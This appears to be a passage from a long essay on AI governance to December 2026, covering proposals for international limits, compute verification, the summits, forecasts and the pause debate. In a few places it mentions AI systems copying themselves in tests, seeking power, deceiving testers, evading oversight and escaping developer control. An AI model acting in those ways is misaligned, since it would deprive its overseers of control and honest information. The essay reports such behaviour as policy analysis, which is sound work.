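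Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis developed a similar idea that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would jointly run the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, share the benefits, and ban such work everywhere else in their territory. Narrower AI products could continue. Having only one lab would end the race between labs, but it would also give that lab enormous power. The three wrote that they were not addressing whether a ban was politically feasible or what rules would enforce it, which were the hardest questions.

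Yudkowsky called for a global cap on training compute in TIME in March 2023, with no exception for governments or armed forces, and Miotti and Akash Wasil included one in *Taking control* later that year. Such a cap would not need a joint laboratory, and it would have to fall as algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky was unusually explicit about what to do if a state refused international limits. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike, and should fear war less than a violation of the limits. This follows from his belief that a violation could kill everyone. But a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, and a government that doubts the danger from AI has no reason to make one.

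### The red lines of Beijing and Venice

The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
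- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses without human direction;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception supports the other four, because if a model could fool its testers, they could not know whether it had broken the others. The scientists wanted countries to register large training runs and adopt matching national rules. An international audit would check those rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement.

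Red lines avoid the main weakness of a compute cap, since they apply to a dangerous model however efficiently a developer trained it. But they depend on capability tests, which can miss what a model is able to do, and a developer may cross a line before anyone notices. Some developers have probably already crossed the line on AI systems copying themselves, since several systems have done so in tests.

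In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would prepare for emergencies and agree on minimum measures, such as registering models and setting warning thresholds. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before deploying a model above certain thresholds. The group also asked for funding for verification research, because states could not yet reliably check one another's claims. The signatories spoke for themselves, so the statements show that some eminent Chinese scientists supported red lines but not that their government did.

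| Design | What it would limit | Who would check | A state that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA (OpenAI) | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | International inspectors | No penalty named |
| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Unlicensed models, companies and data centres | National regulators, with an international body auditing countries | Loses trade in AI products and perhaps chips |
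| Single laboratory (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis) | All advanced AI development elsewhere | Member states | Left open |
| Global compute cap (Yudkowsky) | Training runs above a falling ceiling | States, by tracking chip sales | Military force as a last resort |
| Red lines (Beijing and Venice) | Five dangerous abilities or behaviours | National regulators and an international audit | Loses access to global markets |

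### How inspectors would verify a compute limit

Most of these designs needed a way to tell how much computing power a developer had used. Yonadav Shavit, then a Harvard doctoral student, described one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. Trager and colleagues cited his work as a way for regulators to check that a company had trained a model on the hardware it had declared. His method and their proposals together give roughly the following procedure.

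1. **Count the chips.** Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record who buys it. Owners report when they sell, move or scrap one. A few companies make nearly all such chips, which makes new ones fairly easy to count. But there was no international register in 2023 or 2024, and Trager and colleagues recommended only that governments explore one. Nvidia had already sold millions of chips without it.
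2. **Inspect the data centres.** Inspectors visit large sites and compare the chips there with the register. They look for undeclared sites using satellite images and electricity records. These techniques existed, but no international body had the right to enter a private data centre and count its chips.
3. **Record what the chips do.** Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, which an inspector can collect later. Chips on the market did not do this in a form that an owner could not tamper with.
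4. **Check the training records.** The developer keeps the training program, a record of the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches and see whether they get the same results. Researchers had early versions of this method, but had not shown that it would defeat a developer who forged the records carefully. They also needed a way to do it without exposing trade secrets.
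5. **Add up the operations and respond.** Inspectors compare the total with the limit, and states act if it is too high. The arithmetic was easy. States had not agreed how to count a model trained in several runs or countries, or who would decide that someone had broken the rules.

The procedure could work for very large runs because the power they use is difficult to hide. As a rough example, suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. An A100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 1.1 × 10^19 operations a day, so 100,000 of them would take about three months to reach the limit. The chips alone would draw around 40 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 chips would need about 25 years, so inspectors could largely ignore it unless its owner linked it to others.

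Inspectors could also check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country has a million registered chips and uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random chip has a 10 per cent chance of holding evidence. Inspectors who check 50 chips would miss the run about once in 200 times (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). If the limit were 10^25, the run would need only 10,000 chips, and the same inspection would miss it 60 per cent of the time. Inspectors would then have to check about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

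All of this depends on the chip register being complete. If a country keeps 100,000 chips off it, inspectors can examine the registered ones for years and find nothing. Counting chips was therefore the most urgent of the missing steps, and delay made it harder because every unregistered sale added another chip to trace.

States could have begun with rougher checks, such as national registers and visits to the largest sites, while researchers worked on the rest. They had not done so by May 2025, when *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed about 400 open questions for researchers at MIRI and elsewhere, including which chips governments would need to monitor during a halt and how to monitor the ones they knew about. Barnett and Scher called the missing technical, legal and institutional machinery an "Off Switch" and argued that even people who doubted the danger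 should want the world to have one.

### What states signed

Trager and colleagues had hoped that a global summit would set milestones for the new organisation they proposed, and that states would agree on its structure within six months. The first summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union.

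Researchers had good reason to like parts of the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and mentioned the difficulty of keeping such models aligned with human intent. Few governments had discussed that problem a year earlier. The signatories also agreed that many of the risks were inherently international and best handled through cooperation, and they planned to meet again. Quartz reported Sunak as saying that the summit's agreements showed "both the political will and the capability to control this technology".

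But the signatories agreed to control very little. They would identify shared risks, build scientific knowledge about them, and develop their own national policies, working together "as appropriate". They accepted that countries' approaches might differ because of their circumstances and laws. The declaration set no limit on any model, assigned no one to check compliance, and set no consequences for a country that ignored it. It gave reason to hope that governments would keep talking about catastrophe, but any hope that it would lead to a treaty depended on what later summits might add.

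At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which set out their plan for shared thresholds of severe risk. They named AI abilities that might cross such a threshold, including helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight, and replicating without human permission. Several of these closely matched the red lines from Beijing two months earlier.

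"Thresholds" was the most promising word in any of the summit texts for researchers who wanted international limits, because a threshold that governments had agreed on could become the point at which a regulator stops a model. The ministers planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in France, which gave them a rough deadline.

The statement gave more reason to hope for shared definitions than for shared limits. Ministers did not say that a country would have to stop a model that crossed a threshold. They described their role as managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, which could leave out models that labs kept for their own use. China did not sign, so the agreement covered fewer of the countries that mattered than the vaguer Bletchley Declaration.

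In Venice that September, the scientists called the two summits promising first steps and evidence that states could cooperate despite their rivalries, but wrote that states had to go further. This was a fair reading, since the summits had produced safety institutes and an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, and Seoul had been more specific than Bletchley. If each later summit had added as much, states might have had the outline of an agreement by 2026.

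The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to work together on research, testing methods and guidance, and tried out a joint test of an existing model. The network could have helped a later international agency, since countries can't enforce a common threshold if their tests produce different results. But it was a group of technical bodies with no power over companies, and China was not a member. The future of the American institute, which convened the meeting, was in doubt because Trump had won the election two weeks earlier.

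### Paris, February 2025

France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment, jobs and access to the technology. When it opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul were no longer a main subject. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no thresholds for dangerous models.

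The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

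At this point, many researchers stopped expecting the summits to lead to international limits. Losing the American government's support mattered more than another weak statement, since the earlier statements had been weak too. Most of the leading labs were American, and every design for limits except a military one needed Washington either to regulate those labs or to let others inspect them. Britain, which had started the summits, also dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name that week.

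Campaigning continued in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The Trump administration rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI, as quoted later in Deccan Herald. In November, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted.

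### The position in December 2026

A few weeks before the campaigners' deadline, states have not agreed on red lines or a limit on training. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reported that the American government would instead press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

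The US push to avoid new AI regulators largely succeeded. On 2 September, all the G20's members backed an agreement that favours existing regulators over new ones, as TechRepublic reported in *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with productivity, industry and economic growth. China and Russia both supported it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). That same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to try to control the technology. Such suspicion would be a problem for any plan that gave American officials or companies a large part in setting the standards.

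Later that month, fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as the Atlantic Council noted in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After three days of talks in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The channel could still matter if a model escaped its developer's control and spread to computers in the other country, because one government could warn the other, which might otherwise mistake the incident for an attack.

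The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave a more hopeful account, in which the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would restrict how armies use AI but not what labs may build.

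BigGo also reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Trager and colleagues had wanted to use chip exports to reward countries that met safety standards. The American restrictions target China as a rival, whatever its safety rules, so China can't get them lifted by meeting such standards. The restrictions therefore encourage China to build its own chips and give it no reason to accept inspections.

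### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency later this month, now has the most ambitious plan of any government. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he gave more detail and named the plan the Manchester Compact.

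Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, and he read parts of it to MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. Burnham concluded that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction.

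He wants countries to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

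The guardrails on openness and independent checks correspond to the mandatory reporting and outside testing that researchers wanted from national governments in 2023. The guardrail on human control resembles the Beijing scientists' red line against AI that improves itself without approval, but Burnham has so far stated an aim rather than a prohibition. The Prime Minister's Office mentions no limit on training compute, no point at which a developer would have to stop, and no penalty for a country that stays out.

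Britain's first goal is agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which recounts Politico's reporting. This is a sensible place to start because Britain and every other G20 member have just agreed to be wary of new regulators, and existing national bodies could apply common standards without a new agency. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Trager and colleagues also took financial rules as a model, and noted that some effective standards bodies had formed without a treaty.

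Those precedents worked partly because a country that ignored the standards could lose business. Burnham has not proposed a similar penalty for AI, and he would need the United States, the largest AI market, to make one effective. Politico's list of obstacles includes American reservations, China's ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within the British government.

Britain has no dedicated law on frontier AI to offer as an example. Burnham intends to seek international agreement before legislating, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Trager and colleagues expected leading countries to regulate their own labs first and then harmonise the rules. Burnham's approach avoids burdening British companies alone, but if negotiations fail, Britain could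 be left with neither an agreement nor a law.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of the proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. Researchers will then be able to see whether "step in" means that a developer must be able to halt a model or that someone outside the company could order the developer to do so.

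## How likely researchers thought government action was

Some of the people who pushed hardest for government limits on AI in 2023 and 2024 also wrote that they did not expect to get them. Others predicted laws they thought would be bad, or opposed laws they thought would never pass. In hindsight, it is easy to confuse what people asked for with what they expected. Even signing the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause is weak evidence of what someone expected or wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that when a forum popular with people worried about catastrophic risks held a debate on pausing AI that September, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. People had signed the letter to support various stronger or vaguer ideas.

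### Forecasts and bets

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy. Only five or six answered each question on average, so the median forecasts are rough. Participants gave a 15 per cent chance that the US would require reporting of large training runs by 2026, and the same chance that it would restrict computing power by 2027. They gave a 16 per cent chance of a treaty by 2030 requiring the US and China to be open with each other about large training runs. Overall, they thought it unlikely that any American policy before 2027 would do much to reduce existential risk.

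About six months later, Biden ordered companies to report large training runs. Workshop participants were too pessimistic about this measure, the mildest of those they considered, which a president could introduce without Congress. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement was no longer in force by 2026. So far, the participants have been right to doubt that governments would limit computing power.

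Many participants thought a disaster would make governments act, though they expected that limits on training compute would probably not follow quickly. They put the chance of US limits by 2025 at 30 per cent if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, and at 10 per cent otherwise. They defined such a catastrophe broadly, as any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. They thought one was 80 per cent likely by 2030.

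The researchers thought companies were more likely to make commitments than governments were to act. They gave a 50 per cent chance that, before 2027, three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment. The Seoul commitments came close to this a year later.

Forecasters began answering Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) on 17 May 2023, the day after Altman's Senate testimony. Their forecast was 10 per cent in October 2024 and 0.1 per cent near the question's close at the end of 2025. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, thought licensing was more likely. Their question, *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, drew on Muehlhauser's policy ideas and covered a longer period.

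| Measure | Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting of large training runs by 2026 | Workshop, spring 2023 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| US limits on computing power by 2027 | Workshop, spring 2023 | 15% | None |
| US–China treaty on training runs by 2030 | Workshop, spring 2023 | 16% | None |
| US or California training licence before 2026 | Metaculus, October 2024 | 10% | Did not happen |
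| The same licence | Manifold, September 2024 | 24% | Did not happen |
| US licence for frontier models by 2028 | Manifold, September 2024 | 39% | None |
| US testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 | Manifold, September 2024 | 82% | None at federal level |

The Manifold figures deserve little weight. Only 19 people had traded on the 2028 licence, and Manifold traders gave just a 17 per cent chance to a regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027. It is also unclear how many forecasters on either site worked on AI safety. But the large gap between 39 per cent for licences and 82 per cent for testing fits the general view that governments would find testing easier to accept.

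A separate Manifold market, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, would resolve "yes" only if, before 2025, the US committed to a binding rule with a numerical threshold and real restrictions, such as permits or penalties for unsafe training. Biden's order had a threshold but didn't restrict what companies could train. The market resolved "no" in January 2025.

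Samuel Hammond made the boldest prediction. In August 2023, he bet that Congress would pass a major AI law by 10 January 2025. He would win $400 if it did and lose $800 if it didn't, so he needed at least a two in three chance of winning to break even (800 ÷ 1,200). In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), Hammond said he expected a shock similar to the pandemic to make politicians take AI seriously within 12 to 18 months. He acknowledged that Congress was usually slow, had a backlog of other bills and faced an election. But in 2020, also an election year, it had passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

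He was more confident in his bet than in his article, where he wrote that the probability might not be high in absolute terms. He did not expect a good law, since he suspected Congress would "mess it up by default". The bet also covered laws on subjects such as privacy, so he could have won it without Congress restraining frontier labs. Congress appears to have passed no law that would have won him the bet. A related market shown on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* had fallen to 3 per cent.

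Forecasters remained doubtful in July 2026, when 820 of them gave a 21 per cent chance that the US would enact a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year (Metaculus, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*).

### The Rethink Priorities survey

The largest survey of the field's plans took place in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The think tank Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, sent the survey to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) answered.

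In the main questions of Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, respondents described their "theory of victory", the overall plan they thought could get humanity through the arrival of very powerful AI with good long-term results. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and suggested others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

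Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results only on request and restricts how it can be passed on, so there is no public count of how many respondents relied on governments. Even the full answers about funding would not show what respondents expected governments to do, because someone might want to fund work towards a treaty while thinking it had a 2 per cent chance of success. The published design does show that the field had no settled plan. Rethink Priorities called limited "strategic clarity" a key bottleneck, and the list of 53 goals suggests the same.

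The survey's timing is also a problem, because a member of the team later commented that events since then had opened several "policy windows" and that the list of goals might now seem to have odd omissions. The comment is a recollection, but it fits the change in politics during 2023.

### What people said without giving numbers

Most of the prominent statements expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers. In October 2023, while arguing for company policies, Christiano wrote that a global pause seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. That month, in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky thought broad agreement on pausing under certain conditions was more likely than agreement on pausing immediately, but he gave no probability for either. He had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy, but thought somebody should try campaigning, partly to find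 out whether the public would respond.

MIRI was the clearest that it was pursuing policy work despite low odds of success. In January 2024, it wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. The unexpectedly serious public response in 2023 gave it a "glimmer of hope". By April, it described itself as "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments, though it still believed its campaign would probably fail.

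Someone who thinks a worldwide halt is unlikely might still campaign for one. Suppose they put the chance of extinction at 80 per cent if governments do nothing and almost zero if governments impose a halt. A campaign that raises the chance of a halt from 3 to 5 per cent would reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points (0.02 × 0.8). That is a small reduction, but it could still be the best available to someone who expects technical research to achieve less.

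MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", meaning the ability to halt AI development later. It might be useful if a serious but survivable disaster changed politicians' minds. Barnett and Scher went on to study the idea.

One reader replied that MIRI had given up on research too soon. The reader counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and noted that science sometimes advances suddenly, as physics did with Einstein. The reader wanted more people to try new approaches. Another worried that if alignment research made progress, or merely seemed to, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. A MIRI supporter accepted that risk, saying that an organisation whose predictions fail ought to lose credibility. The supporter also admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if researchers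 were likely to solve alignment in time.

Others were optimistic about government. After Biden's executive order, one forum writer argued that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed society would ignore the danger. The writer gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that, by 2035, American rules would include sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. This is one of the few confident forecasts on record from someone within the debate. The writer concluded that people should concentrate on making regulation good, since it would probably come without their help.

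The evidence suggests that researchers thought a pause, a treaty or limits on training unlikely. They had more reason to expect reporting and testing, especially after an executive order in October 2023 required the first and encouraged the second. Estimates for licensing range from 10 to 39 per cent, which suggests that researchers thought it possible but did not expect it. Many supporters of licensing gave no estimate. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, listed its feasibility as an open question. These statements are better evidence than recollections written after 2025, by which time people knew that Trump had revoked the order and could easily remember having been more doubtful than they were.

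### The argument that a pause would backfire

The participants in the September 2023 debate all thought AI could be dangerous but disagreed about whether governments should stop it. The participants announced in *Debate series* (2023) included staff from MIRI, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, a campaigner for a pause, and an anonymous researcher at a major lab.

Researchers disagreed about when a pause should start and how long it should last. Some wanted to save it until just before AI became dangerous, when they would have better models to study. Others wanted to pause until governments had set up a regulator, or to stop indefinitely. An immediate pause with a fixed end date had little support, partly because of fears, shared by Karnofsky, that AI development would rapidly catch up afterwards. If the computing power available for the largest training run grew fourfold a year, a two-year pause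 could end with a sixteenfold jump, giving researchers no chance to learn from the models in between. Critics called this a "compute overhang". Karnofsky's preferred pause would also have covered chip production. One sceptic pointed out that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for such an overhang.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made the most detailed case against a pause. Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, thought governments would probably never establish a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims. Belrose argued that a partial pause would push work to countries that had not joined. The least cautious researchers could move their projects there without leaving home, by renting computers remotely. Countries outside the pause would try to catch up, creating pressure to end it abruptly. Safety research would also suffer, because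 researchers need advanced models to experiment on and might have to ask officials for permission.

David Manheim, another participant, replied that nobody had proposed the immediate, temporary pause Belrose was attacking, and he agreed that nobody could enforce one. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforce existing laws on AI while negotiating an international system that would allow only models shown to be safe. Belrose answered that calling a measure a stop-gap did not guarantee that a global agreement would follow, and that without one, the countries that had acted would face all the problems she had listed.

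They also argued about precedents for a ban. One commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that no powerful and profitable or military technology had been effectively banned in 150 years. Manheim named human cloning, which Grace had also cited, and ozone-damaging chemicals, though industry found substitutes for those. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent because they gave their owners a military advantage. Treaties slowed their spread but didn't persuade the leading powers to give them up. Manheim later said the commenter had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought.

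Belrose opposed even a pause that worked. She put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent, because she thought enforcing it would probably require some form of global government. She put existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent, roughly a twentieth of her estimate for tyranny. But someone who thought alignment had a 50 per cent chance of failing could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the pause. Manheim came to believe that most of the disagreement was about predictions like these rather than values.

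Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate on Astral Codex Ten, thought the worry about world dictatorship was silly, since the usual problem with treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work. This answers the fear of tyranny well, but it also supports Belrose's other claim, that a global pause was unlikely.

### The argument that regulation would strengthen the riskiest companies

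Critics of licensing feared that governments would act and make matters worse. In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, whose group fast.ai teaches machine learning, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. He favoured openness and wide consultation.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a similar case through short stories set under an imaginary AI regulator. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on a minor face recognition fault because the regulator won't approve the model until it is fixed. In another, a small group can't get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless safety experiment, while large labs and defence contractors easily get approval. In a third,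 a licensing law removes useful open models from the market and leaves a few giant companies selling access to AI. The author did not expect every story to come true, but strongly expected to see more than one of the patterns if heavy regulation passed.

A law could plausibly fail in these ways, and the story about the safety researcher is especially hard to dismiss because a regulator can most easily check what its rules measure. But this doesn't show that the harm would outweigh the benefit. In a discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a commenter summarised the supporters' position as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because a world without it would be worse. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that supporters had not thought much about how regulatory capture might increase the risk from AI. That was somewhat unfair to Anderljung and colleagues, who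 had listed capture as an unresolved danger. But he was right that "we have to try" does not settle whether a particular law would help.

### The fear that campaigning would make AI a partisan issue

Belrose expected the question of when to end a pause to become a culture-war issue, almost unrelated to the state of safety research. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, had a more immediate worry about tactics and compared campaigners with people who oppose new housing. Those people rarely say they oppose housing. Instead, they ask for homes to be affordable and attractive and to spare bird habitats, which few people can object to. The comparison suggests that demanding reasonable conditions might slow AI more effectively than demanding a halt.

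Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, thought campaigners should take their case to the public. She argued that people worried about AI had mostly tried to persuade companies and officials, although the public in most Western countries already disliked AI and could pressure politicians.

MIRI also rejected advice to be more diplomatic, though it left protests to others. In May 2024, it said that many other groups were already seeking compromises, and that people at those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It feared that normal bargaining would reduce legislation to "ineffective compromises", and thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death. MIRI accepted that it might get fewer invitations for a while because of its bluntness.

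The fear of partisanship has come only partly true. Biden's order ended after the White House changed parties, as Karnofsky had feared would happen to a pause based on executive orders. But Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together across party lines, and in July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The remaining divisions are hard to blame on campaigners, since Republicans had other reasons to dislike Biden's order and many already opposed new regulation of business.

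## How much alignment work depended on government action

Researchers who doubted that governments would restrain the labs still had to decide what to work on. Most had a theory of change, the steps by which they expected their work to reduce risk. For example, a researcher designs a test, a lab runs it and finds that a new model could help someone make a weapon, and a regulator stops the release. If no regulator has that power, the test helps only if the lab itself decides not to release the model.

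One way to judge how much a line of work depended on governments is to ask which of its steps would still work if governments never acted. The work depended fully on them if it would then do almost nothing to reduce risk. It depended partly on them if it would help only at labs willing to accept burdens that their rivals avoid, and not at all if labs had good reasons of their own to use it. These grades are rough because most lines of work had more than one purpose.

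### Dangerous-capability evaluations

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR's basic mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". METR started from a story about how a model might cause a catastrophe and worked out what the model would have to do at each stage. It then turned those steps into tasks that a computer could run repeatedly. For instance, a model trying to copy itself might have to find criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tried to prevent this. METR couldn't let a model deal with real criminals, so it had to invent a substitute, and each substitution made the test less realistic.

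METR could not tell a lab what to do after a test, and it needed the lab's permission to publish what it had learned. Barnes told Filan that labs were not obliged to give METR access to their models, and that METR usually had to sign a confidentiality agreement when they did. She said no one should consider METR to be overseeing the labs until outside evaluators had guaranteed access and the right to disclose something about their results. Policy work took up only about 10 per cent of METR's effort.

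*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it wanted to build methods for any evaluator, whether in a government, a lab or an independent organisation. This made its work less dependent on government action, because a lab can respond to a worrying result by protecting its model better, and a published result can inform people even if no law follows. In March 2025, for example, METR published a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom (2026) mentions showing versions of it in more than 20 talks.

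Evaluations have changed what at least one lab does. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for company safety policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credited the company's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, and he thought they would have given it less priority without the policy. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he had helped to invent the policy he was judging.

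The same post describes a problem that voluntary testing does not solve. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A regulator could set a rule for such cases, such as requiring developers to assume the worst until they have better evidence. Without a regulator, the lab makes that choice while its competitors are releasing new models, so alignment work depends partly on government action.

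### Safety cases

The scientists who met in Venice wanted developers to write safety cases, or structured arguments that their systems were safe enough. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers' ability to "explain why their systems are sufficiently safe" became more important as systems became more capable. They wanted companies to use safety cases for their own decisions, and regulators to use them to check whether companies met safety requirements.

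The safety case approach assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think it is safe. It spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Developers in those industries had mostly followed fixed design rules, and critics thought the rules did not encourage them to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases worked. Some critics thought safety cases gave false assurance, because good ones are very difficult to write or review.

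Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 operations and available to anyone with a free account. Its developer considers the risk unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model is incapable of causing such harm, citing test results, experts' reports and forecasts. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

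No developer could confirm that a model's yearly risk was below one in ten million just by watching it. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years of operation with nothing going wrong (3 ÷ 10^-7). The developer has to rely mainly on reasoning about what the model can do, and somebody has to judge whether that reasoning is good enough.

If governments do nothing, whoever reviews a company's safety case works for the company or was chosen by it. Writing the safety case can still be useful, since people often notice gaps in their reasoning when they have to write it down. For example, a safety policy may say that models below a certain threshold need no extra protection, and a safety case would have to explain why such models are safe. A board that took the safety case seriously might delay a release because of it.

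Safety cases depended partly on government for the models of 2024, and would depend on it almost entirely once developers could no longer argue that their models were incapable of catastrophe. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. An honest developer might therefore fail to write an adequate case and have to hold its model back while its rivals continued.

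### Demonstrations of misaligned behaviour

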